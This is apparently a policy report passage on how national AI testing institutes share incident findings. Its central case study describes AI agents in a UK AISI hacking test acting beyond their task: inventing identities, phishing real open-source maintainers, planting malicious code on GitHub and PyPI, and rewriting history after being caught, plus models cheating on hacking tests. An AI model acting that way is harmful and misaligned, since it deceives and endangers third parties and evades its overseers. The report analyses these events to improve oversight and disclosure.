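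Developers have reason to fear leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a task force RUSI has formed with experts from AI laboratories, evaluators and the security world. RUSI's researchers found that evaluators may keep access to models indefinitely after they stop needing it, because there are no standard procedures for revoking it, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. A developer that worries about one institute's security will worry more when several institutes are involved.

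Developers can also leave an institute out of pre-release testing, which gives it good reason to be careful about what it passes on to other governments. After Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first, British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, IT Pro reported, citing the Financial Times. The government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the week before.

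The counterargument is that partners have little reason to rely on an institute that can't warn them. A smaller member might provide translators, graders and local knowledge for joint tests in the hope of hearing early about dangerous models. If it learns of a flaw only from the developer's blog, it may build its own testing team or negotiate with developers directly. Thurnherr also sees sharing as a way for the two leading institutes to build trust and to let others contribute to research instead of repeating it. Both benefits shrink if the UK and US institutes share only harmless information.

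Strict confidentiality doesn't guarantee access either. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI so that American systems could be secured first, and no public account blames a British leak. An institute that kept everything confidential would have faced the same request. A developer that stopped working with UK AISI over a carefully limited warning to Canada would also lose expert testing of the kind that helped developers in 2025.

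These replies weaken the case for hiding the existence of a serious flaw from every other government for months, though I don't think they defeat the case for keeping a working attack secret until the developer has fixed it. A short warning that gives the product, the type of weakness and the date of the fix would be of little use to an attacker and might help a partner decide which systems to check.

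### What a better agreement could remove

Access agreements are the easiest limit to change, because the two parties that wrote them can rewrite them, as the US center did by May 2026. A developer could agree in advance that an institute may send a short warning to named partners once a flaw is fixed, or after a set number of days if it isn't. Security researchers already do something similar with software companies, commonly giving them about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. An institute could disclose less than those researchers do, since its warning would go to governments rather than the public and could omit the details of the attack.

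The clause would also have to cover models that never reach the market, so its deadline should run from the discovery or the repair rather than from the launch. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a partial solution for the model's name, which is to give each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. Two institutes could then check whether they had tested the same version without telling a third what it was.

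Consent of this kind would remove most of the difficulty with US trade-secret law and Britain's duty of confidence. It might not be enough in the EU, where the AI Office would also want a confidentiality arrangement with the receiving government and a clear answer on whether an institute counts as a regulatory authority under Article 78. The members could negotiate the arrangement themselves, but only EU lawmakers or courts could definitively settle the article's meaning.

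An agreement with a developer can't declassify information. Governments could still write two versions of a report, as they often do with intelligence, and send the less sensitive one to all ten members. Writing a second version takes effort, and someone has to decide that sharing with the other members justifies it.

Some risk would remain under any agreement, although secure channels and a short list of recipients reduce it. Technology may help protect test questions. US CAISI's work with OpenMined aims to enable secure evaluations between organisations, and Bucknall and colleagues discuss cryptographic and hardware methods that could let a tester run a private test on a private model. If these methods become practical, a partner could check a finding without seeing the developer's model or showing the developer its questions. The partner would still need the developer's permission to run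 the test.

A law could replace that permission. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but didn't rule out legislating on testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In the US, President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. If that statement has legal force, the federal government would have a source of incident reports that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill.

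An institute with legal powers would have less reason to fear that a developer would stop cooperating. But laws that force companies to hand over secrets usually also protect those secrets, as the EU's Article 78 does. A new law could therefore give an institute much more information without giving it any more freedom to share it, unless the law also allowed warnings to foreign institutes.

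## How did the 2025 turn toward security change what is shared?

In 2025 the British and American governments renamed their institutes and gave them remits centred on national security. That December the network dropped "safety" from its name. New remits can affect sharing even if contracts and laws stay the same, because an institute can't report a kind of failure it no longer looks for. But there is no public record of the members exchanging incident reports before 2025, so outsiders can't show that such exchanges have declined, though they can compare what the institutes test, which agencies they work with and how far the US takes part.

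### The British institute

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

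Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He said other parts of his department would deal with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

Kyle was partly right about continuity. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute's aims had covered chemical and biological weapons from the beginning, along with the possibility of humans losing control of a very capable AI. But according to eWeek, the institute's stated goal in November 2023 was to explore "all the risks", including social harms, which was wider than the goal Kyle described.

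Loss of control stayed in the remit. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Covering risks from the models themselves matters for incidents like the Hugging Face hack, in which no criminal directed OpenAI's models.

### The American institute

The US followed on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing AI. Its main tasks are to:

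- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and search the latter for back doors and other hidden behaviour
- develop tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies
- help industry to write voluntary standards

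Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But he still wanted commercial systems to meet US national security standards, so he was objecting to rules on companies, not to security testing.

The center's other task is to represent US interests abroad. It should guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. The US Department of Commerce did not mention the network or sharing findings with allies. Kyle, by contrast, had told Parliament that his institute's research "will be shared with our allies", although he did not promise to share incident reports.

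The American position on foreign regulation gives US CAISI a reason to be careful with incident reports in particular. Most of the leading developers are American, and a foreign regulator could use a detailed account of an American model's failure as evidence against its developer. The EU AI Office, a member of the network, is such a regulator. Nobody has shown that US CAISI withheld a report for this reason, but the incentive follows from its published tasks.

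Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

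The center's second renaming, in 2026, probably means less than the first. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI. NIST's description of the center on its website still begins almost word for word as it did in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The network loses the word "safety"

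When the members renamed the network in December 2025, the UK government attributed the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of building trust, which his government considers vital to AI adoption. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the UK institute, said it would help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI".

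The network's new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". The network shifted its focus to measurement, although its two leading members moved toward security. MLex highlighted the loss of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* also mentioned the British institute's own renaming.

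The focus on measurement has at least two plausible explanations. Measurement may have been the subject that all ten members could still agree on, including the US government, which disliked the old vocabulary, and the members who had blocked a new name earlier in the year. Or the leading members may have wanted to handle sensitive matters elsewhere and use the network for work on methods. No public account explains why the members who had opposed a new name gave way.

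### Which failures count

The clearest loss is information about bias. Suppose that employers in several countries use the same general-purpose model to rank job applicants, and it starts marking down older people. That could be an incident under both the OECD's definition and the EU's reporting rules. But the UK institute no longer has a mandate to look into it, and nothing similar appears among the American center's tasks. The EU AI Office could therefore receive a report that its two most experienced testing partners had no use for.

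In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was "deeply concerned". A foreign institute with evidence of bias could still send it to another team in the British technology department. But that team isn't a member of the network, and the institute might not know whom to contact.

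The members' joint tests changed less than the institutes' remits. None of the published exercises had set out to measure bias before the British and American institutes were renamed. The July 2025 exercise covered fraud, leaks and hacking. A simpler explanation for these new subjects than the turn toward security, which they also suit, is that companies had begun to sell agents, which can move money and break into computers. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks, and it had no part in the British and American decisions.

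The governments are also still interested in incidents. By December 2026 NIST had announced that the US center was issuing key practices for "Incident Readiness and Response" in the training and evaluation of AI. This advice is relevant to cases like the Hugging Face hack, which began in a test environment. The practices are public, so the other nine members can use them. But they are general advice on handling incidents, which is different from telling a partner that a particular model has just escaped.

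A security remit may even make governments more interested in this kind of failure. An official who doubts that a model could have bad intentions can still see that a stranger's server has been hacked. If governments treat such events as security breaches, the agencies that already collect breach reports could collect these too.

### Who the institutes work with

After the renaming, the UK institute's named partners included the defence ministry's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and Britain's cyber agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security.

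The renamings made the institutes' government partners more prominent, but much of this cooperation had begun earlier. Kyle wrote that the UK institute would "continue to work closely" with its partners across government, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start". The US institute had set up a task force with defence and other national security agencies in November 2024, the month the network launched.

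Unlike young AI institutes, cyber and intelligence agencies have security-cleared staff, encrypted networks and long practice in warning one another about flaws before criminals find them. But they share information along alliance lines, which is a difficulty for the International Network because only four of its ten members belong to the Five Eyes.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes countries jointly warned governments and businesses about frontier AI and cyberattacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The warning was public, so the six network members outside the Five Eyes could read it. The network's members test models for these same hacking abilities, but the network has issued no known warning of this kind.

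### How widely the US is willing to share

The US took a leading role in the network in 2024 but was missing from the two joint exercises that followed the pilot. The first, on language, ended almost four months before Lutnick announced the renaming, so the renaming can't explain that absence. The change of president in January 2025 or a shortage of staff might explain it.

The center is short of people and money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. An institute this short-staffed might fail to warn a partner because nobody had time to write the warning.

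Authority over the center has also been moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. That month, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. The White House has also had upheavals. Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, had managed the many agencies involved for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

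People from intelligence and cybersecurity may brief a close ally in secret sooner than staff at a standards agency would, but take longer to tell nine partners at once. This is a guess about their habits, though it fits the events of late 2026 reasonably well.

| | Before the renamings | Afterwards | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that count | The UK's stated goal covered all risks; joint tests covered privacy, crime and jailbreaks but did not target bias | Bias is outside the UK institute's remit; joint tests covered fraud, leaks and hacking | Companies began to sell agents |
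| Usual partners | Other institutes, with defence and security agencies already involved | The same, with security agencies named prominently in both remits | Models became more dangerous, so more findings were sensitive |
| US willingness to share | Chaired the network and helped to lead the pilot, but was absent from the language exercise | Absent from the agent exercise; hosted the San Diego meeting; asked developers in 2026 to delay British access to new models | A new president in January 2025; few staff and a small budget |

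Of these causes, the models' growing ability is probably the hardest to separate from the new remits. A test in 2024 might have shown that a model would help a thief remove a security tag, but by late 2026 tests had revealed weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Any government would classify more findings of the second kind, whatever its institute was called.

A change of government explains less of the turn toward security in Britain. The Labour government had been in office for seven months when it renamed the institute, and it kept the staff and most of their work.

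### Did security narrow the network or keep it together?

One view is that a security focus leaves all ten members of the network with only test methods, statistics and good practice to share. The reasoning is that as institutes concentrate on weapons and hacking, more of their findings become secret and go only to cleared allies. The network's output since December 2025 largely fits this pattern.

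The turn toward security can't have narrowed the network by removing incidents from its mission, because the members had already left them out of their mission statement in November 2024, before either renaming. A better argument is that the turn ended the chance of a later agreement on incidents. The members had called their plans "a first step", and under other governments such an agreement might have followed.

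The opposite view is that the focus on security gives members access to channels that already work and gives the US a reason to stay. An American administration that campaigns against foreign regulation has less reason to object to a group that compares test methods than to one that looks like a group of regulators, since American companies benefit if other governments test their products competently. The US did stay. It hosted the San Diego meeting after renaming its own institute, and in February 2026 it published its own account of what the members had agreed. If it had left, the network would have lost the country where most leading developers are based.

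Continued US participation in the network is less useful if the US shares only methods. The secure channels existed long before 2025, so renaming the AI institutes did little to create them. At most, it brought the institutes closer to the people who use those channels. The two views also differ over who should benefit. A British official may reasonably think that secret briefings between allies work well, but a Kenyan official, who doesn't receive them, has no reason to agree.

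### An American framework that partners may not have seen

In August 2026 the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models under the June executive order, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials had not disclosed the document, the measurements it uses, or when companies would start. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) added that officials would not say who had seen the framework.

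Some details came out after officials met technology companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the text, but that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right demanded that the framework be published.

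Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the government's records on the framework, sued for them, and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called the result "very partly" revealing.

The White House may have given the framework to allied governments in private, but there is no public record that it did. If it didn't, American technology companies know more about how the US tests models than the Japanese or French institute does, and American results would be hard to use even when the US shares them. The network's pilot showed how much a score depends on the way testers write their prompts, so a partner who hears that a model "passed" an American test needs to know what the test was.

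There are good reasons to keep the test questions and the threshold for dangerous hacking ability secret, but those reasons apply much less to a general description of the process. The US and the other members agreed in February 2026 that others should be able to repeat a test. That agreement makes the silence about an entire framework six months later harder to defend.

The exemption also matters to partners, who particularly need warnings about models that a developer can't recall. The American center can still test these models outside the framework, as it did with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but the framework would produce no findings to share about the exempt models.

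### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The best recent example of an urgent warning began with tests of unreleased models. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These discoveries are evaluation findings, not incidents. The news then spread in this order:

1. The companies "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI. They are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries.
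2. Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery "from its U.S. partner through classified channels", in the words of Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The date of this briefing isn't public either.
3. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned the public of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems "currently in use". It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.
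4. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid. The prime minister's office endorsed the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).
5. On 5 December the two companies explained publicly that they had made the discoveries while testing their models.

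Neither the network nor the two AI institutes appear in this sequence. The institutes may have known, since US CAISI belongs to NIST, which publishes the post-quantum standards, and UK AISI works with the NCSC. Canada and Australia could have heard through the Five Eyes, and the US may have briefed other allies quietly. But Britain is the only other member of the network whose government is publicly known to have received a secret briefing.

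A government relying on public statements would have been confused that week. On 30 November, Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer cryptography. Martin reported that the NSA's notice left it unclear whether its warning was about that research, and the NCSC clarified this only the next day. Whitehouse declined to identify the affected algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

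The other governments probably did not lose much in the first few days. The British and American authorities both said there was no immediate threat to the public, and the remedy, moving to the newer standards, was already public. But outsiders had no way to judge how urgent the move was. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, brought forward their own moves by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. An official in Nairobi or Seoul who saw both dates would have had to choose between them without knowing which algorithms were weak.

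The US government also influenced what the rest of the world heard, because the companies consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". This was reasonable, since careless wording might have pointed attackers to the weakness, but it meant that a foreign institute with its own agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI couldn't count on hearing directly from the company. In September, the White House had insisted on a similar order of priority for access to new models.

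Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. All ten members could read the details on the same day as everyone else. How a finding was shared seems to have depended more on whether it endangered working systems than on whether it concerned security.

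A secret channel carried a sensitive warning to an ally before the public heard of it, and supporters of the security turn can fairly point to this. But the channel had little to do with the events of 2025. British and American codebreakers have shared secrets since the 1940s, and the NSA would very likely have told its British partner about broken cryptography even if both AI institutes had kept "safety" in their names.

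Cryptography is also an unusually easy case, because the NSA and the NCSC protect codes as part of their job and immediately recognized that the news concerned them. Many AI failures have no such agency to handle them. If a tester found that a model was hiding its mistakes from the people monitoring it, staff at other AI institutes would be the foreign officials best able to use the warning, but a message between cyber agencies might never reach them.

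## Who was told when the UK institute had an incident of its own in July 2026?

In late July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing tried to trick real programmers into accepting malicious code. The incident is the clearest public test so far of whether the network's members tell one another about incidents, because the usual obstacles to sharing were fairly small. The institute had run the evaluation itself and held the logs. It also named the models publicly a week later, so any duty of confidentiality to the developers can't have stopped it from telling other members for longer than that.

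The published accounts give the dates when some of the people involved found out, but they don't show whether any other member of the network heard before the public did.

### What the agents did

The task was to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI ran it 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an older one. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

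Most of them came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It picked an open-source project that had nothing to do with the test, apparently by mistake. It then proposed a change containing hidden malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It also invented people to endorse the change and wrote to the project's maintainers under false names. A maintainer refused to approve the change.

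UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so the OECD might class the whole event as a hazard rather than an incident. Some actions did have limited effects. A diagram from the institute's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows that a suspicious GitHub user opened the code in an isolated environment, to which the agent then briefly had access.

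The agents hadn't escaped from anything, because UK AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack but, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out, didn't specify which uses of the internet were allowed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve by the intended route.

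The rate is probably the most useful figure for another government planning a similar test. Mythos 5 broke its limits in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models never did in 44 runs. At Mythos 5's rate, another institute that ran it ten times under the same conditions would have had about a 90% chance of at least one such run, assuming the runs were independent. This estimate is rough because the runs weren't independent, as some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left on GitHub.

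### Who knew, and when

The table combines the dates that UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have published. It includes that month's other test incidents because news of one repeatedly led to the discovery of another.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face | Everyone |
| 24 July | Anthropic found three incidents in its own past tests, one of them involving Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
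| 25 July | UK AISI's runs began | |
| 27 July | Anthropic reported its three incidents to those involved | Its testing partner, Irregular, and at least two of the three affected organisations |
| 28 July | UK AISI detected and contained its incident | UK AISI |
| 29 July | Irregular reported that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its three incidents | Everyone |
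| Between 28 July and 4 August | UK AISI gave notice of the agents' activity | GitHub, the users the agents had dealt with and other affected parties |
| 3 August | UK AISI reported its incident to OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 4 August | UK AISI published its incident report | Everyone |
| 9 September | Anthropic published a fourth incident, from January | Everyone |
| 1 October | UK AISI described its new security measures | Everyone |
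| 23 October | UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour | Everyone |

A stranger on GitHub was very probably the first person to notice that something was wrong. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes how this user publicly identified the malware, after which the agent rewrote its code history and arranged more fake endorsements. The agent must have still been running when the user identified the malware, and UK AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert. The user presumably didn't know that the code came from a British government test.

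On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's own security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. To find out what else had happened, the institute then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, and began scanning about 40,000 older test runs for similar behaviour.

OpenAI heard about the incident six days after the alert and one day before publication. UK AISI didn't say in its post when it told Anthropic, whose model was responsible for nearly all the actions. Anthropic knew by 4 August, because it gave a statement to the news site Axios for *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

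Six days is slow compared with 2025, when US CAISI reported the ChatGPT Agent flaws to OpenAI immediately. UK AISI may have wanted to finish its review first, and OpenAI had less to fix because the models had misbehaved in a configuration unavailable to ordinary customers. There may also have been no agreed procedure. OpenAI responded to the incidents by planning "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" for outside testing, which suggests the existing ones were unclear.

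UK AISI also announced that it intended to have METR, which evaluates AI models, conduct an independent review. On 4 August the two organisations were still discussing the review's scope.

### Would an earlier warning have helped?

UK AISI had some warning, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack four days before the institute's runs began. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the hack the first publicly known incident of its kind.

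The news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's search through 141,006 past runs. Anthropic started the search on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified three incidents by Friday. On Saturday, UK AISI began running agents with open internet access.

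The two organisations may have drawn different lessons because their tests differed. OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier using a previously unknown flaw, so the obvious response was for others to check their own barriers. UK AISI's test deliberately had no barrier to the internet. The institute wrote afterwards that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Private word of the Hugging Face hack a week sooner would probably have made little difference, because the main facts were public in time and the institute didn't apply them to a test that looked different.

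UK AISI had two other reasons for caution that week. On 21 July it published a study that found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Two days later it posted the network's new guidance, which advised turning off unneeded internet access. But UK AISI thought this test needed internet access, and the guidance didn't cover agents.

Anthropic's discovery of 24 July would have been much more useful to UK AISI, which began running the same model, Mythos 5, with internet access the next day. In one of the three incidents, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The model first reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded, wrongly, that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

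Anthropic did not mention telling any government about this before it published, though it may have done so informally. If it had told UK AISI on the Friday, the institute would have known that a model it was about to run 43 times had recently attacked third parties. Even a call on Monday 27 July, when Anthropic contacted Irregular and the affected organisations, would have come while UK AISI's agents were still active, and might have cut short the most serious run, which lasted at least 34 hours.

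UK AISI would probably have acted on such a call, because on 28 July it stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models within about an hour of seeing the evidence. But an institute reacts faster to its own incident than to someone else's, and Anthropic's explanation made its own case look less relevant. Anthropic's prompt had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, while UK AISI had openly given its agents access.

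The missing warning was from a developer to a tester. Full information sharing among all ten members would not have prevented the incident unless Anthropic had first warned one of them.

### Did any other institute hear before the public?

In its blog post, UK AISI named no foreign institute and did not mention the network, whose members had met in Seoul earlier that month. It referred to the Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies only for their general security advice.

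This silence is weak evidence that nobody was told. The post also leaves out that UK AISI had informed OpenAI the day before, which outsiders know only because OpenAI mentioned it. UK AISI could easily have left out other notices too. The post is only a summary of the full technical report, which runs to 35 pages according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, so an omission from the post is weaker evidence than an omission from the report would be.

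UK AISI said in its post that it had contacted GitHub, GitHub's users and other affected parties, and that it planned an outside review. It didn't say whether it had warned its fellow institutes, and evidently didn't expect the public to ask. If the network had an established duty to warn members, one might expect the institute to mention having fulfilled it.

Some members had better opportunities than others to hear privately:

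- *The United States.* UK AISI's blog lists a joint test with US CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, among its posts of 23 July. The two institutes' hacking specialists were therefore probably in contact that week.
- *Australia.* In May the British and Australian institutes had announced an agreement to share research findings. An incident report isn't quite a research finding, but the agreement gave staff on both sides a reason to talk.
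- *The EU.* The AI Office could have heard from the developers. But OpenAI itself learned of the incident only on 3 August, and the EU's code of practice allows five days to report even a serious cybersecurity breach. A punctual report could have arrived after publication.

News of the incident could also have spread through Britain's NCSC. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the agency supported the security changes that the institute had made by 1 October. If the NCSC knew of the incident in July, it could have told its Five Eyes counterparts. All of this is inferred from who normally talks to whom, and none of it shows that a warning was sent.

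Members' actions after 4 August can't settle the question either, because by then anyone could read the report. For instance, the Australian government's cyber security website has guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*, but it could have published that without a private briefing from the British.

### Publishing to everyone or warning partners first

UK AISI disclosed the incident publicly within a week. For most purposes of incident sharing, this was probably better than telling only the other nine members.

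The main reason for publication is that it reaches people outside the network. The incidents of that month happened at or through OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and UK AISI, and only UK AISI belongs to the network. A confidential message among ten governments would not have reached private testers such as Irregular, or the volunteer open-source maintainers who stopped the worst attack. Publication also treats members equally.

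The events of July also show that publishing one incident helps people find others. OpenAI's post of 21 July prompted Anthropic's review, which led Anthropic to contact Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a test. Irregular was probably following up what Anthropic had told it, since both sets of incidents came from the same testing environment. If so, OpenAI learned of this incident partly because it had published the first one eight days earlier.

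Publication is weaker on speed. By midday on 28 July, UK AISI's team knew that an agent with internet access had put malicious code on GitHub. The institute could have sent a short, general warning that afternoon to anyone running similar tests, without revealing a developer's secrets. Before telling the public, it reasonably wanted to know how many runs had gone wrong and whether anyone had been harmed.

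Anthropic's experience shows the risk of hurrying. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's wish to disclose quickly affected its first search, which relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, the company found that those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A private channel is better suited to this problem, because a few specialists can receive an uncertain report and then a correction a few days later. But Anthropic corrected its public account too, and the early version had already been useful to others.

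It's less clear which route is better for detail. UK AISI released far more than a bare warning required. The technical report covers five factors that may have contributed and includes extracts from the main agent's reasoning. The institute replaced the names of people and accounts with labels and didn't identify the open-source project. Another institute investigating the incident would still prefer the complete transcripts and the original task. Anthropic evidently got some of this material, since its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) analyses all nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong.

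The most valuable details took longest to become public because UK AISI had to discover them first. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test as a closed simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often decided its targets were simulated, for reasons that didn't hold up. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

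Readers in August could have thought the problem was limited to Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 actions. Evidence of a wider problem came out eleven weeks later. An institute testing a different model in September would have benefited from the interim results, which UK AISI could have shared with partners well before the results were ready for publication.

The follow-up work also turned the incident into an evaluation finding, which the network already knows how to share. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this type more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Other institutes could check this finding if they had the simulation. Members with no arrangement for exchanging incident reports can therefore still learn from an incident once somebody has built a test from it, though months later.

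The risk of *harm from disclosure* was low in this case. Security specialists already know about fake accounts, deceptive emails and malicious code in proposed changes, and the report gives attackers no new methods. In this respect, the incident was quite different from the cryptographic weaknesses of December. A members-only channel is most useful for information that would be dangerous in public, but UK AISI could remove the sensitive parts of this report by deleting some names.

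Publishing brought the institute criticism and legal questions. Willison wrote that it was "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given open internet access and no filters. The Record asked whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, and the Cabinet Office did not immediately respond. Other institutes may suspect that UK AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1 because of the incident, though nobody has shown this, and may become less willing to publish as a result.

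Publicity also put pressure on UK AISI to improve. In the August report it promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs them. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had made those changes, and in October it reported publicly that it had made them. If it had told only nine friendly governments about the incident, it could have made the same promises, but outsiders could not have held it to them.

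All of this depended on UK AISI's choice, and the institute already published unusually openly. The US center runs similar tests and had stopped publishing its research by November. If the US center's agents attacked strangers on GitHub, the other nine members might hear about it only from GitHub, the developer or the victims.

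## What have outsiders proposed that the network share, and would it work?

Researchers outside government began proposing rules for sharing before the network first met. Members have since adopted much of the advice about tests but, as far as the public record shows, hardly any about incidents. None of the main proposals sets out a full scheme, with deadlines and named recipients, for an institute to report an incident to the other nine.

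### Thurnherr's three categories

The most detailed proposal is Thurnherr's, which covers what the UK and US institutes should share with the other members. These two have the closest contact with leading developers, so they hold much of the information the others lack.

Thurnherr argues that sharing would also help the two institutes. If the members agree on test methods and safety standards, British and American companies face fewer conflicting demands, and developers have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness builds trust with other governments, and partners who see the two institutes' research early can build on it instead of repeating it.

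The main risks are leaks and the loss of developers' trust. Thurnherr also lists three smaller problems that she leaves out of her framework. Preparing information for others takes time and money. If everyone relies on one institute's results, nobody may check them, and the network's pilot showed that a single institute can easily get a score wrong. An institute that has told its partners about a strategy may find it harder to change it.

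Thurnherr proposes sorting information by whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the two institutes would share it by default. If either is yes, they would keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, they would decide case by case.

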